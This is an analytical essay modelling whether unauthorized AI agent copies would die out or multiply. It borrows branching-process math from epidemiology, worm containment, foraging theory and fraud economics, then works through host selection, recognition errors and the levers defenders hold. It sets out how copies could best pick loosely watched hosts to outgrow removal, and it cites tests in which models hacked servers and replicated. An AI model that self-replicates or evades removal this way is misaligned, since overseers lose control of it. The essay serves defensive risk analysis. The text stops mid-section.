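# How search costs, imperfect knowledge and the risk of discovery limit the spread of AI copies

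## Copies, hosts and the reproduction number

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, by running commands, calling other software and acting on the results. Anyone who has an agent's files and enough computing power can run a second copy alongside the first. An agent with access to other computers could copy itself without instructions, and researchers have already had agents do this in contained tests. If it happened outside anybody's control, whether the copies died out or multiplied would depend on how many further copies each one made, on average, before somebody stopped it.

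### What counts as a copy, and what makes a host permissive

A copy is a running instance of an AI agent that can itself set up further instances. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, similarly describes self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the agent's model weights (the numbers learned in training), application code and software environment. Files that sit unused on a disk do not count as a copy. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, a mathematical model of growing agent populations, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) also exclude an agent that merely moves or restarts, and they count a controller and its subagents as one unit. Their definition is wider in that it includes recruiting an AI system that is already running.

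A host is a machine, account or service on which a copy could run. On a permissive host, a copy lasts long enough to make many more copies, while on a strict host something soon stops it. Real hosts vary by degree, but two types are enough for the argument.

Hosts are mostly permissive for mundane reasons. A test server that a team forgot to switch off, with idle processors and nobody reading its logs, would be permissive. So would a machine whose owner gets an alert but takes three weeks to act on it. A cloud account with a spending cap and staff who answer alarms would be strict. A host can also be strict without anyone recognising the copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test setting in which an automated process periodically scales services down to reclaim computing resources. A process like that would remove a copy along with everything else.

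Many machines are loosely watched. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable hosts running Ollama, a program for using open AI models on one's own hardware. The Hacker News (2026) reported that these hosts sit on both cloud and home networks, outside the monitoring that AI platforms apply by default. Over 293 days of scanning, a persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. The study measured exposure rather than how long an uninvited program would last, so neither figure is a count of permissive hosts. The owner of a home computer may notice a sluggish machine sooner than a company notices one busy server among thousands.

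### The threshold at one

The effective reproduction number, R, is the mean number of new working copies that a newly placed copy sets up before its removal, under present conditions. The term comes from epidemiology. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* (Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam, 2014) distinguishes it from the basic reproduction number, R0, which describes the first case in a population where everyone is susceptible. For AI copies, present conditions include how closely defenders watch their machines and how the copies pick their hosts, so R is not a fixed property of the agent.

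The standard model is a branching process. It starts with one copy, which sets up a random number of new copies (perhaps none) and then disappears. Each new copy does the same, independently of the others. If each copy sets up R new copies on average, the expected number of copies is R in the first new generation, R² in the second, and so on. Including the original, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1.

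*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses the same formula to compare two pathogens, neither of which can sustain itself in humans. The mean outbreak is 1.1 cases when R0 is 0.1 and 10 cases when R0 is 0.9. The mean rises steeply as R0 nears the threshold of 1, doubling to 20 cases when R0 increases from 0.9 to 0.95.

Extinction is certain when the reproduction number R is below 1, and it can still happen when R is above 1 because the first few copies may all fail by chance. Arinaminpathy and McLean give the probability of early extinction as 1/R0 raised to the power n, where n is the number of initial cases. That formula fits copies that face a constant risk of removal and place new copies at a constant average rate. At an R of 2, a single copy's line dies out half the time, and the lines of ten copies placed separately all die out about once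 in a thousand times.

Keeping R below 1 makes each lineage of unauthorized AI copies die out, but the population persists if an outside source keeps producing new ones. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, models this case with branching processes. Each arrival adds an expected 1/(1 − R) copies, counting itself. If ten arrive every generation and R is 0.5, the expected population settles at 20, and it grows if the supply does.

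R is also hard to measure from small numbers. In principle, one can work backwards through the formula from the average size of observed clusters to R. Blumberg and colleagues studied Middle East respiratory syndrome, a viral disease, in the Arabian Peninsula. Before June 2013 there were 81 cases in 21 chains of transmission, and earlier work had put R at 0.74 (uncertainty range 0.53 to 1.03). After that date there were 28 cases in 19 chains, for an estimate of 0.32 (0.14 to 0.65). The lower estimate could reflect successful control, but the ranges overlapped, and the data were too weak for Blumberg and colleagues to conclude that R had fallen. An investigator with a few dozen sightings of AI copies would have a similar problem, and probably a worse one if some copies went unseen.

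The model also assumes that copies act independently and that suitable hosts do not run out. Either assumption can be wrong. Crawley and Tanaka show that when copies succeed more often by working together, a small population can shrink while a larger population of the same agents grows.

### Hosts of different types

So far we have assumed that every copy has the same prospects. When hosts differ, the number of new copies that a copy sets up depends on where it runs, and the number that those copies set up in turn depends on where they run. Epidemiologists handle this with a table of averages called the next-generation matrix. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, defines the entry in row i and column j as the number of new infections in group i that one infected individual in group j causes. For AI copies, j is the type of host the parent runs on, and i is the type the new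 copy runs on.

*Empirical Estimation of R 0 for Unknown Transmission Functions*, a paper on chronic wasting disease, gives a small example of how simple counting can mislead. Each infected male infects 2 males, and each infected female infects 4 males and 3 females. Starting from a single female, successive generations contain 1, 7, 29 and 103 infections. The growth factor is 7 at first, then about 4.1, then 3.6, and it falls towards 3 as the mix of males and females settles. That long-run factor of 3 is the reproduction number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of infections by sex.

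An evaluator can also underestimate growth by counting only descendants of the same type. Cadotte gives a matrix in which each of two types produces on average 0.75 descendants of its own type and 0.5 of the other. An evaluator who used only the 0.75 would expect both types to die out, but together they grow by a factor of 1.25 per generation.

R is much simpler to calculate if a new copy's host type does not depend on its parent's. Every generation then has the same expected mix of hosts, and each new copy has the same expected number of offspring. R is the average of the host types' offspring numbers, weighted by how often copies land on each type. These weights may differ from how common each type is, so a copy that chose its hosts well would raise R without changing the hosts.

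An experiment supports the averaging. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, modelled viruses that land at random on susceptible or fully resistant hosts. Resistant hosts produce no new infections, so R is R0 times the susceptible share. A virus with an R0 of 2.5 therefore cannot spread once 60% of hosts resist it, unless it mutates. They then mixed susceptible and resistant bacteria in steps of 10%, infected each mixture with about 300 phages (viruses that attack bacteria), and found that outbreaks became less frequent once resistance reached a threshold. Phages cannot choose their hosts, so the experiment does not measure how much choosing would help.

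A separate branch of the theory deals with choice. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, study branching processes in which a controller picks an action for every individual, for instance to make extinction as unlikely as possible. The controller needs no memory or randomness, because always taking the same action for a given type does as well as any other plan. But this controller knows every type and every probability in advance, while a copy looking for somewhere to run would usually have to learn them.

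### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real agent or network.

The unit of effort is one probe, in which a copy reaches one host and looks at it once. Of the hosts that copies probe, 5% are permissive (d = 0.05). Trying to set up a copy on a host takes as much effort as 20 probes (k = 20), so reaching a host and placing a copy there takes 21 units. Before removal, a copy can use 60 units on average on a permissive host (B_P = 60) but only 4 on a strict one (B_S = 4). Every attempt at placement succeeds, an assumption that favors the agent.

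Suppose first that copies use whatever hosts they find. A copy on a permissive host then sets up an average of 60/21 = 2.86 new copies, and a copy on a strict host sets up 4/21 = 0.19. A copy on a strict host lasts 4 units on average, while a placement takes 21, so strict hosts would produce no new copies if these times were fixed. Because both times vary, a copy on a strict host occasionally finishes a placement before it is removed.

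With 5% of new copies landing on permissive hosts whatever the parent's type, the matrix of mean offspring looks like this (rounded):

| Host of the new copy | Parent on a permissive host | Parent on a strict host |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Strict | 2.71 | 0.18 |
| All hosts | 2.86 | 0.19 |

The weighted average is R = (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 4)/21 = 0.32. One newly placed copy leads to 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5 copies, including itself. More than half of the copying happens on strict hosts because there are so many of them.

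A lucky start has a limited effect on the spread. A copy that happens to land on a permissive host sets up 2.86 others on average, but most of those land on strict hosts, so the next two generations average 0.93 and 0.30 copies. The expected total is about 5, including the first copy. Someone who saw only the first burst could easily mistake it for the start of sustained growth.

If every copy started with a complete list of permissive hosts, it would still have to reach each host and set up the new copy. A placement would therefore still take 21 units, but every new copy would have 60 units to use, so R would be 60/21 = 2.86. By the formula for early extinction, a single copy would still die out about 35% of the time, but five copies placed separately would all die out only about once in 200 times. If selecting hosts used no units, R would reach 1 even if only about 30% of placements went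 to permissive hosts, which is six times their share among probed hosts.

The independence assumption matters. Chabas and colleagues allow for a chance that a virus lands on the same type of host as the one it came from. If that chance is 30% in this example and the remaining placements are random, R rises from 0.32 to 0.97 without any selection. Real networks probably have some of this clustering, since a careless administrator may run many machines. The example leaves it out to isolate the effect of choosing hosts.

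The almost ninefold rise from 0.32 to 2.86 comes entirely from where copies go. The rise may be smaller when a copy has to find permissive hosts, judge them and probe them while others may be watching. Searching takes effort that the copy could have spent on placing new copies. The signs that a host is permissive can be misleading, so a copy may spend the full effort of placement on a host that turns out to be strict. Each probe also carries some chance that a defender notices it and removes the copy that made it.

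## What it costs to find a permissive host

To estimate the search costs of a copy that has no list of permissive hosts, suppose that one probe shows for certain whether a host is permissive, and that probing carries no risk of discovery. Both assumptions favor the copy, so a real copy with the same lifetime and costs would do worse.

Suppose also that copies place new copies only on permissive hosts. If a fraction d of the probed hosts are permissive, a copy makes 1/d probes on average for each find, just as someone rolling a die waits six rolls on average for a six. It then spends k on the placement. Each new copy therefore costs 1/d + k, and a copy on a permissive host has B_P to spend, which gives

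R = B_P/(1/d + k) = d·B_P/(1 + k·d).

Every new copy lands on a permissive host and has the same B_P, so the formula holds for each generation.

With the illustrative numbers, finding a permissive host takes 20 probes and placing a copy there takes another 20 units, so R = 60/40 = 1.5. That is about half of the 2.86 that copies with a complete list would reach, and well above the 0.32 for copies that use whatever they find. Searching lowers R but doesn't stop the spread, because R is still above 1. By the formula for early extinction, a single copy's line would still die out about two times in three.

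An R of 1.5 is probably somewhat high even under these assumptions. Dividing the mean lifetime by the mean effort per placement is exact only if that effort varies a lot from one placement to the next. If setup always took exactly 20 units, and only the search and the copy's lifetime varied, many copies would be removed partway through a placement and R would be about 1.2.

Setting R to 1 in the formula gives the smallest permissive share that can sustain spread:

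d = 1/(B_P − k).

In the example, the threshold for the permissive share is 1/40, or 2.5% of probed hosts. If B_P is no larger than k, no permissive share is large enough, because on average a copy lacks the resources for even one placement.

R rises quickly at first as the share of permissive hosts grows, then levels off. It is 0.5 when 1% of hosts are permissive, 1.5 at 5% and 2.4 at 20%. Once permissive hosts are easy to find, most of the resources needed for a new copy go to placing it, so a further increase in their share raises R only a little.

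### The same threshold for computer worms

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. The worms of the early 2000s found new machines by trying random internet addresses. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi modeled this kind of worm as a branching process in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*. In their model, each infected machine scans at most M random addresses. A fraction p of all addresses belong to vulnerable machines, and a scan that reaches one infects it. Each infected machine therefore infects M·p others on average, and the worm is certain to die out if and only if M is at most 1/p.

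This is the search formula with k = 0, p in place of d, and M in place of B_P. It also shows how much rarity alone can limit spread. About 360,000 machines were vulnerable to the Code Red worm of 2001, which Sellke and colleagues put at a density of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ among the 4.3 billion possible addresses. A limit of 11,930 scans per machine would have made extinction certain. For the Slammer worm, with 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit was 35,791. At densities like these, it would hardly matter if placing a copy took the equivalent of 20 probes, added to a search of nearly 12,000.

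An outbreak that is certain to die out can still do a lot of damage first, so Sellke and colleagues also calculated how large it would get. With a limit of 10,000 scans, Code Red would have had an R of about 0.83. Starting from ten infected machines, the total number infected would stay below 360, about 0.1% of the vulnerable population, with probability 0.99. Lowering the limit to 5,000 would keep the total to 27 or fewer with probability 0.95. They simulated the 10,000-scan case 1,000 times, and the results closely matched the theory.

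The limit applies to the total number of scans over weeks, however fast they happen. Older defenses capped the rate, for instance at one new address per second, which slows fast worms but doesn't catch worms that scan below the cap. Sellke and colleagues proposed counting the distinct addresses each machine contacts and taking a machine offline for inspection when it reaches the limit, which works even if nobody recognises the worm. The limit also seemed unlikely to disrupt ordinary users. In a 30-day record of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 distinct addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a limit of 5,000 would have stopped none of them.

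An AI copy that can make at most M probes finds M·d permissive hosts on average, so capping M at 1/d keeps R at or below 1, however long the copy lasts and however easy placement is. In the worked example, though, 1/d is only 20 hosts, and a cap that low would interrupt a good deal of normal work. The scheme suits cases where permissive hosts are as rare as machines with one particular flaw. It also assumes random scanning (Sellke and colleagues left worms that favor certain addresses to later work) and may work only if nearly everyone adopts it.

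### When it pays to be choosy

Worms of this kind didn't select their targets, and the formula explains why they had little reason to. Suppose strict hosts yield nothing at all (B_S = 0). Copies that place on every host they reach then have an R of d·B_P/(1 + k), while copies that place only on permissive hosts have d·B_P/(1 + k·d). Selection multiplies R by

(1 + k)/(1 + k·d).

With k = 20 and d = 0.05, the factor is 10.5. Being choosy helps only by reducing the number of placements, so when placing a new copy takes no more effort than looking (k = 0), a copy loses nothing by trying every host and the factor is exactly 1.

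In the example, a copy on a strict host still has 4 units to spend, so it has to either use such hosts or pass them over. Ecologists have studied this kind of choice in animals. *Optimal foraging* (Charnov, 1976) models how broad a predator's diet should be when it meets prey at random. Each type of prey gives a certain amount of energy and takes a certain time to handle. The predator should take a poorer type only if that type gives more energy per unit of handling time than the predator could gain per unit of total time, including searching, by ignoring it.

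The model carries over almost term for term. The energy corresponds to the lifetime effort that a new copy will have on the host, since that effort is what produces the next generation, and the handling time corresponds to the placement cost. A copy aiming for the highest R should therefore accept a type of host only if

B/k > the R attainable without that type.

R is the lifetime effort a copy gains per probe divided by the effort it spends per probe. Accepting another type adds some multiple of B to the numerator and the same multiple of k to the denominator. The new R therefore lies between the old R and B/k, so R rises exactly when B/k is greater than the old R.

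In the example, B/k for strict hosts is 4/20 = 0.2, far below 1.5, so copies do best to skip them. Using strict hosts would raise R only if copies lasted longer on them or permissive hosts became much rarer. The first would require a copy to last more than 30 units on a strict host, where 30 is half its time on a permissive one. The second would require permissive hosts to fall below a share of about 0.36%, where selective copies have an R of 0.2.

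By the same argument, a type of host on which a copy can spend less than the cost of one placement (B below k) can never lift R past 1. Accepting such a host raises R only if R is already below B/k, which is less than 1, and R stays below B/k afterwards. An evaluator assessing whether copies could sustain themselves can therefore ignore all such hosts, however numerous, provided that the copies can recognise and skip them.

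The multiple depends on how common the extra type is, and it affects how far R moves but not the direction. Cressman, Křivan and colleagues (2014) state the ecological version in *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior*, where the decision to take the poorer prey depends only on the chance of meeting the better prey. They also give the "zero-one rule", that a forager should either always or never take a type, except exactly at the threshold, where it makes no difference.

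Real animals follow the rule only loosely. Charnov found that a mantid's behavior agreed with his predictions, but he could not rule out several other explanations. Cressman and colleagues describe the evidence as encouraging but equivocal, because most foragers are only partly selective. One proposed reason is that predators misclassify prey. In *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, Green (1989) lists the basic model's assumptions, which include perfect, instant and free recognition of prey and full knowledge of how common each type is. He notes that most tests support the theory at least qualitatively, but the prediction researchers test most often is the unsurprising one that animals prefer the most profitable prey.

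None of this evidence is about software, but the argument for copies doesn't depend on it. The rule gives the highest R that copies could reach under the assumptions, which is an upper bound whether or not real agents would follow the rule.

A parasitoid, an insect that lays its eggs in or on other insects, may be a closer parallel to an AI copy than a hunting predator is. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, a simulation study, assumes that parasitoids are limited by the time needed to find hosts, because most die before they run out of eggs. An AI copy doesn't run out of files to copy either. The parallel fails if something other than search and placement is scarce. The diet model has a similar gap. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* points out that the model has problems with animals that find and handle food faster than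 they can digest it. If copies were short of money to rent servers, the model would have to count money as well as effort.

### Highest R, fastest growth and best odds of survival

R is the number of new copies each copy produces, regardless of how long they take to appear. If each copy spends one unit of effort per probe-time (the time one probe takes), then in the example with search, a copy on a permissive host sets up new copies at a rate of 1/40 per probe-time and faces removal at a rate of 1/60. The population therefore grows at a rate of 1/120 per probe-time and doubles about every 83 probe-times. With a complete list, the placement rate is 1/21 and the doubling time is about 22 probe-times. Search thus cuts R by about half and makes the doubling time almost four times as long. Defenders who only slow an outbreak may still gain a lot of time to respond.

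If a probe takes a minute, 83 probe-times is under an hour and a half. If a probe takes an hour, it is three and a half days, but R is still 1.5. Similarly, in Crawley and Tanaka's model without collaboration, the length of an attempt to add agents changes how fast the population grows or shrinks, but whether it grows depends only on the chance of success, the number of agents added per success and the fraction lost during an attempt. This holds only if that fraction stays the same when attempts take longer. If an administrator checks a server every Monday, a slower copy gets less done before each check, so its R is lower.

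The policy with the highest R does not always produce the fastest growth. Suppose strict hosts in the example were much more lenient, so that a copy lasted 27 units there. Under the acceptance rule, copies would still skip them, since 27/20 = 1.35 is less than 1.5. Copies that accepted every host would have a lower R, 1.36, but they would double about every 57 probe-times instead of every 83, because they would spend no time searching and early copies could start making copies of their own sooner.

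Survival is a third aim. In the worked example, where removal strikes at a constant rate, the policy with the fastest growth also gives a copy on a given type of host the lowest chance that its line dies out. In other cases, a faster-growing policy can carry a higher risk of extinction. Suppose a copy can choose between a steady option, which gives two new copies with probability 0.7 and otherwise none, and a gamble, which gives ten new copies with probability 0.2 and otherwise none. The gamble has the higher R, 2.0 against 1.4, and grows faster on average. But a line that always gambles dies out about 83% of the time, compared with 43% for a line that always takes the steady option.

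### Computing the best policy

With two types of host, one can find the best policy by hand. For an analyst with dozens of types, each allowing several actions, the relevant theory is that of branching Markov decision processes, the controlled branching processes that Etessami and colleagues study. The steady option and the gamble make up a very small example. If x is the lowest achievable chance of extinction from one copy, then

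x = the smaller of (0.3 + 0.7x²) and (0.8 + 0.2x¹⁰).

Each expression covers one option. In the first, the line dies immediately with probability 0.3, and otherwise it splits into two independent lines that must both die for it to end. The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.43, which comes from the steady option. With many types, there is one such equation for each, and all of them must hold at the same time.

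Etessami and colleagues gave the first method for solving these systems to any desired precision in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem and the number of digits wanted. The method repeatedly replaces the curved equations with straight-line approximations and solves those by linear programming, a standard optimization technique. It also yields a policy whose extinction probability is as close to the best as desired. The researchers also showed that finding exactly the best policy is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, for which no efficient algorithm was known at the time.

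A nearly best policy can be almost as good as the best one. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from cloud computing in which a job splits into three tasks. The whole job takes 5.8 hours on a reliable server and an average of 6.0 hours on a faster server that often crashes. If urgent work has a 30% chance of interrupting each task on the reliable server, the faster server becomes the better choice, but by less than two minutes. When two policies are this close, it is hard to tell which is better, and choosing the worse one makes little difference.

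A risk analyst could use these methods to calculate an upper limit on what an agent might achieve. If extinction is nearly certain even under the best policy, the analyst need not predict which policy the agent would follow. The limit is only as accurate as the list of types, actions and probabilities used to calculate it. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations*, a 2015 paper, gives algorithms for approximating the best achievable chance that a population ever reaches a given type. An analyst could use them to estimate how likely copies are to reach an especially well-equipped kind of host.

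Hahn and colleagues also consider a controller that doesn't know the probabilities. They prove that, under mild conditions such as every action having a positive cost, a standard trial-and-error learning method eventually finds the lowest expected total cost before extinction. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes. In the worked example, a single copy has 60 units of effort, enough to look at 60 hosts if it never places a new copy.

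These models let the controller choose freely for every individual, without one copy's choice limiting the others'. Mannor and Xu (2012), in *Go Viral, or Not*, studied populations whose shared budget lets only some individuals reproduce in each round. AI copies would be in this position if they paid for computing from one account. Mannor and Xu proved that the population can reach its fastest long-run growth by keeping a fixed mix of types. In their two-type case, a tight budget should go entirely to the type with more offspring. If the best achievable growth rate is negative, the population is certain to die out under every policy. If it is positive, some policy gives a large enough starting population a chance of growing without limit.

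Their second example is the treatment of a tumor with active and dormant cells. If the treatment kills both types evenly, killing 37% of the cells in each round is enough to shrink the tumor. If the survivors are whichever mix regrows fastest, it has to kill 45%. Defenders who remove a share of AI copies in each sweep should probably plan for something like the second case, since the copies they miss will tend to be on the most permissive hosts.

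### What defenders can change

With p_c as the price of a probe (so far 1), the search formula becomes

R = B_P/(p_c/d + k).

Defenders can influence four quantities. Shutting down forgotten servers lowers d. Limiting how many machines a program can contact raises the price of a probe, and checking identity on new accounts raises k. Answering alerts sooner lowers B_P. The table shows the effect of each change in the worked example, first with probes at the original price and then at a tenth of that price.

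| Change | R, probe costs 1 | R, probe costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.73 |
| Half as many permissive hosts | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Probes cost twice as much | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Placements cost twice as much | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Copies last half as long on permissive hosts | 0.75 | 1.36 |

Halving a copy's lifetime always halves R, because all the effort it puts into search and placement comes out of its lifetime effort. Halving the permissive share has the same effect as doubling the effort per probe, since either change doubles the effort needed to find a permissive host and leaves placement effort unchanged. The three values of 1.00 in the first column come from the example's numbers, in which search and placement happen to take 20 units each.

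When R is 0.75, one copy leads to an average of 4 copies in total, including itself. When R is exactly 1, every line still dies out eventually, but the expected total is infinite, and a small error in the estimates could mean that R is actually above 1.

This comparison doesn't show which change is the best use of a defender's money, because the model doesn't include what the changes would cost. Halving the number of permissive hosts could mean tracking down thousands of machines their owners have forgotten. Halving the lifetime means responding twice as fast on machines that now get little response, and either change could be harder to make than the other.

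It does suggest where to start, if permissive hosts differ. Suppose one in ten is so neglected that a copy lasts 600 units there, while the rest allow 60 as before. R is then 2.85. Removing only the neglected tenth, which is 0.5% of all probed hosts, lowers R to 1.42, while removing a random tenth of the permissive hosts would lower it only to 2.7. Neglected hosts raise R far out of proportion to their number, and an average over a sample of hosts could easily miss them.

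### If probing becomes nearly free

One objection is that search costs are temporary, because AI systems keep getting faster and cheaper at short, repetitive tasks like probing a host. If the price of a probe falls towards zero, so does the cost of finding a permissive host, however rare such hosts are.

I don't think the formula offers much of a reply on this point.

The smallest permissive share that sustains spread is now p_c/(B_P − k), so it falls in proportion to the price. At a tenth of the original price it drops from 2.5% to 0.25%, and at a hundredth to 0.025%. The rarity of permissive hosts would then give almost no protection, and a campaign would have to clean up nearly all of them to bring R below 1.

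Even if probing is free, R can rise no higher than B_P/k, which is 3.0 in the example, because the copy still has to pay for each placement. This limit is slightly above the 2.86 for copies with a complete list, because those copies still paid one unit to reach each host. The second column of the table shows how the defenders' options change as probes become cheaper. With cheap probes, halving the number of permissive hosts only brings R from 2.73 to 2.50, while doubling the placement cost or halving the lifetime still cuts it by about half. Either of those two changes alone leaves R above 1, but together they bring it to 0.71.

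Placement may get easier too. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), three AI models with downloadable weights each broke into a vulnerable test server and set up a working copy of themselves there. The copies then did the same to new targets. Until recently, leading models could not complete every step. If probes and placements both took a tenth as many units as in the worked example, a new copy would take 4 units instead of 40, and R would be 15. Copies spreading that fast would soon use up the permissive hosts, so the branching model would describe only the start of the spread.

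Copies also have less reason to search at all when placement takes fewer resources. If each probe still takes as many resources as it did originally, copies following the acceptance rule will use strict hosts as well once k falls below about 1.4, much as worms tried every address.

Defenders could offset a tenfold fall in both costs by removing copies ten times as fast. In the example, they would have to cut the mean lifetime on permissive hosts from 60 units to 6 to bring R back to 1.5, and to less than 4 to bring it below 1. Probes that take less computing time would help copies less if each one still carried the same risk of discovery.

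## Mistaking strict hosts for permissive ones

A real probe shows only signs of whether a host is permissive, not the certain answer that the search formula assumed. A server with idle processors and year-old software may belong to a team that forgot about it, or to one that watches it from a central console.

Two rates describe how good the signs are. The true positive rate, t, is the fraction of permissive hosts that a probe labels permissive, and the false positive rate, f, is the fraction of strict hosts that it labels permissive. The worked example uses t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, which are illustrative, like its other numbers.

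### Why most hosts labelled permissive are strict

Of the 1,000 probed hosts in the example, 50 are permissive and 950 are strict. The probes correctly identify 40 of the permissive hosts, but they also label 95 of the strict ones permissive. A copy would act on these 135 hosts, and about 70% of them are strict, even though about 90% of all the labels are correct.

This is the base-rate problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

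Axelsson considered the defender's side, imagining a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does. The same is true of a copy looking for rare hosts.

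### The reproduction number with errors

For each host it probes, a copy places a new copy on a permissive host with probability d·t and on a strict host with probability (1 − d)·f. The new copies will have B_P or B_S units of effort to spend. The old copy pays 1 for the probe and k for each placement. Dividing the effort gained by the effort spent gives

R = [d·t·B_P + (1 − d)·f·B_S] / [1 + k(d·t + (1 − d)·f)].

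This formula reduces to the search formula when t = 1 and f = 0, and to the formula for copies that use every host they find when t = f = 1.

In the example, R = (2.4 + 0.38)/(1 + 2.7) = 0.75, half of the 1.5 that copies reach with perfect recognition. Most of the loss comes from misplaced copies. For every new copy on a permissive host, the old copies use 25 units on probes, 20 on placing it and 47.5 on placing 2.4 other copies on strict hosts. Those 2.4 copies have fewer than 10 units between them.

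False positives also reduce R more than misses do. If the probes recognised every permissive host (t = 1) but mislabelled a tenth of the strict ones, R would be only 0.87. If they never mislabelled a strict host but missed a fifth of the permissive ones, R would be 1.33. With t at 0.8, f has to fall below about 4% for R to exceed 1. At that threshold, roughly half of the chosen hosts are permissive.

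Recognition errors raise the share of hosts that must be permissive for spread to sustain itself, from 2.5% with perfect recognition to 7.7% with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

Strict hosts matter a good deal when copies can mistake them for permissive ones. Halving the share of permissive hosts lowers R to 0.47, while doubling the resources each probe takes lowers it only to 0.59. The two changes had the same effect under perfect recognition, but now halving the permissive share also makes each "permissive" label less reliable.

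These errors also change what cheap probes can do. With perfect recognition, free probing raised R to 3.0. With t and f fixed at 0.8 and 0.1, free probing raises it from 0.75 to 1.03 and no further, because seven placements in ten still go to strict hosts. (Free probes would also let a copy look at each host many times, which may help it much more.)

Recognition still does harm when R stays below 1. Copies that use any host they find lead to an average of 1.5 copies in total, while copies that select their hosts, making errors at these rates, lead to an average of 4. Both lines die out, but the second leaves almost three times as many copies to find and remove.

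### Where to set the cut-off

An observer can partly choose its two error rates. It usually has something closer to a score than a yes-or-no label, and calls a host permissive if the score is above some cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers f but also lowers t. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every possible cut-off. It runs from the corner where the observer accepts nothing to the corner where it accepts everything. Guessing gives a straight diagonal between the two corners, and better signs bend the curve up and away from that diagonal.

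A common summary of the curve is the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen permissive host scores higher than a randomly chosen strict one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* describes the general theory and a common model in which both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread and different means. Under that model, the example's pair of rates lies on a curve with an AUC of about 0.93.

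A stricter cut-off than the example's, on the same curve, has f at 2.8% and t at only 58%, and it raises R from 0.75 to 0.88. No cut-off on the curve brings R to 1.

### Herley's analysis of scammers

The problem of choosing targets under uncertainty is familiar from the economics of fraud. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated attackers as classifiers with false positives of their own. In his model, a fraction d of potential targets are viable. Attacking a viable target yields a net gain G, and attacking any other target loses the cost of the attempt, C. The expected profit per potential target is

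d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C.

Attacking everyone pays only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the attacker must select, and profit is highest at the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

((1 − d)/d) · (C/G).

At that point, the next few targets the attacker could accept contain one viable target for every G/C failures, so attempting them would just break even. ROC curves flatten as the cut-off becomes more lenient, so a steeper required slope means a stricter cut-off. Rarer viable targets and larger losses from failed attempts both raise the required slope.

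Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an absurd story about West African millions works as a very strict classifier. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long and laborious correspondence. The story puts off nearly everyone who would eventually have seen through the scam, so the few who answer are the best prospects.

The effect of rarity is dramatic. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 and a gain 20 times the cost, Herley calculated the share of viable targets that a profit-maximising attacker would attack:

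| Viable targets in the population | Share of them attacked |
|---|---|
| 1% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 6.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.6% |

From the top row to the bottom, viable targets become 1,000 times rarer, but the number of victims falls by a factor of about 110,000. Most viable targets escape because the attacker can't pick them out at a profit.

Variety among targets protects people in the same way. In one of Herley's examples, with a weaker classifier, the attacker reaches 34% of viable targets when one kind of attack works on all of them. If the same targets fall into 20 equal groups, each needing its own attack, the share drops to about 2%. Permissive hosts might likewise be hard to pick out if they are permissive for many unrelated reasons, each with different signs.

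### From profit to reproduction

A copy trying to spread has no profit to maximise, but its effort has an alternative use. When a copy follows its usual policy, each unit of effort it spends produces R units of lifetime effort in the next generation. A placement takes k units, which would otherwise have produced kR. On a strict host the placement produces only B_S, and on a permissive host it produces B_P. So Herley's two quantities become

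C = kR − B_S and G = B_P − kR.

Setting the derivative of R to zero gives exactly his slope rule with these values substituted. C is positive whenever R is greater than B_S/k, which is another form of the acceptance rule for strict hosts.

Under this translation, spread is sustained (R is above 1) exactly when Herley's expected profit per host, with C and G calculated at R = 1, exceeds the cost of a probe. In the example, C is 16 and G is 40 at R = 1. The gain from a success is therefore only 2.5 times the loss from a failure, whereas Herley's illustrations use ratios of 20 and 100. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the expected profit is 1.6 − 1.52 = 0.08 units per host, far less than the 1 unit that a probe costs.

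Herley compares classifiers with AUCs of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. In the worked example, each at its best cut-off, they would do as follows.

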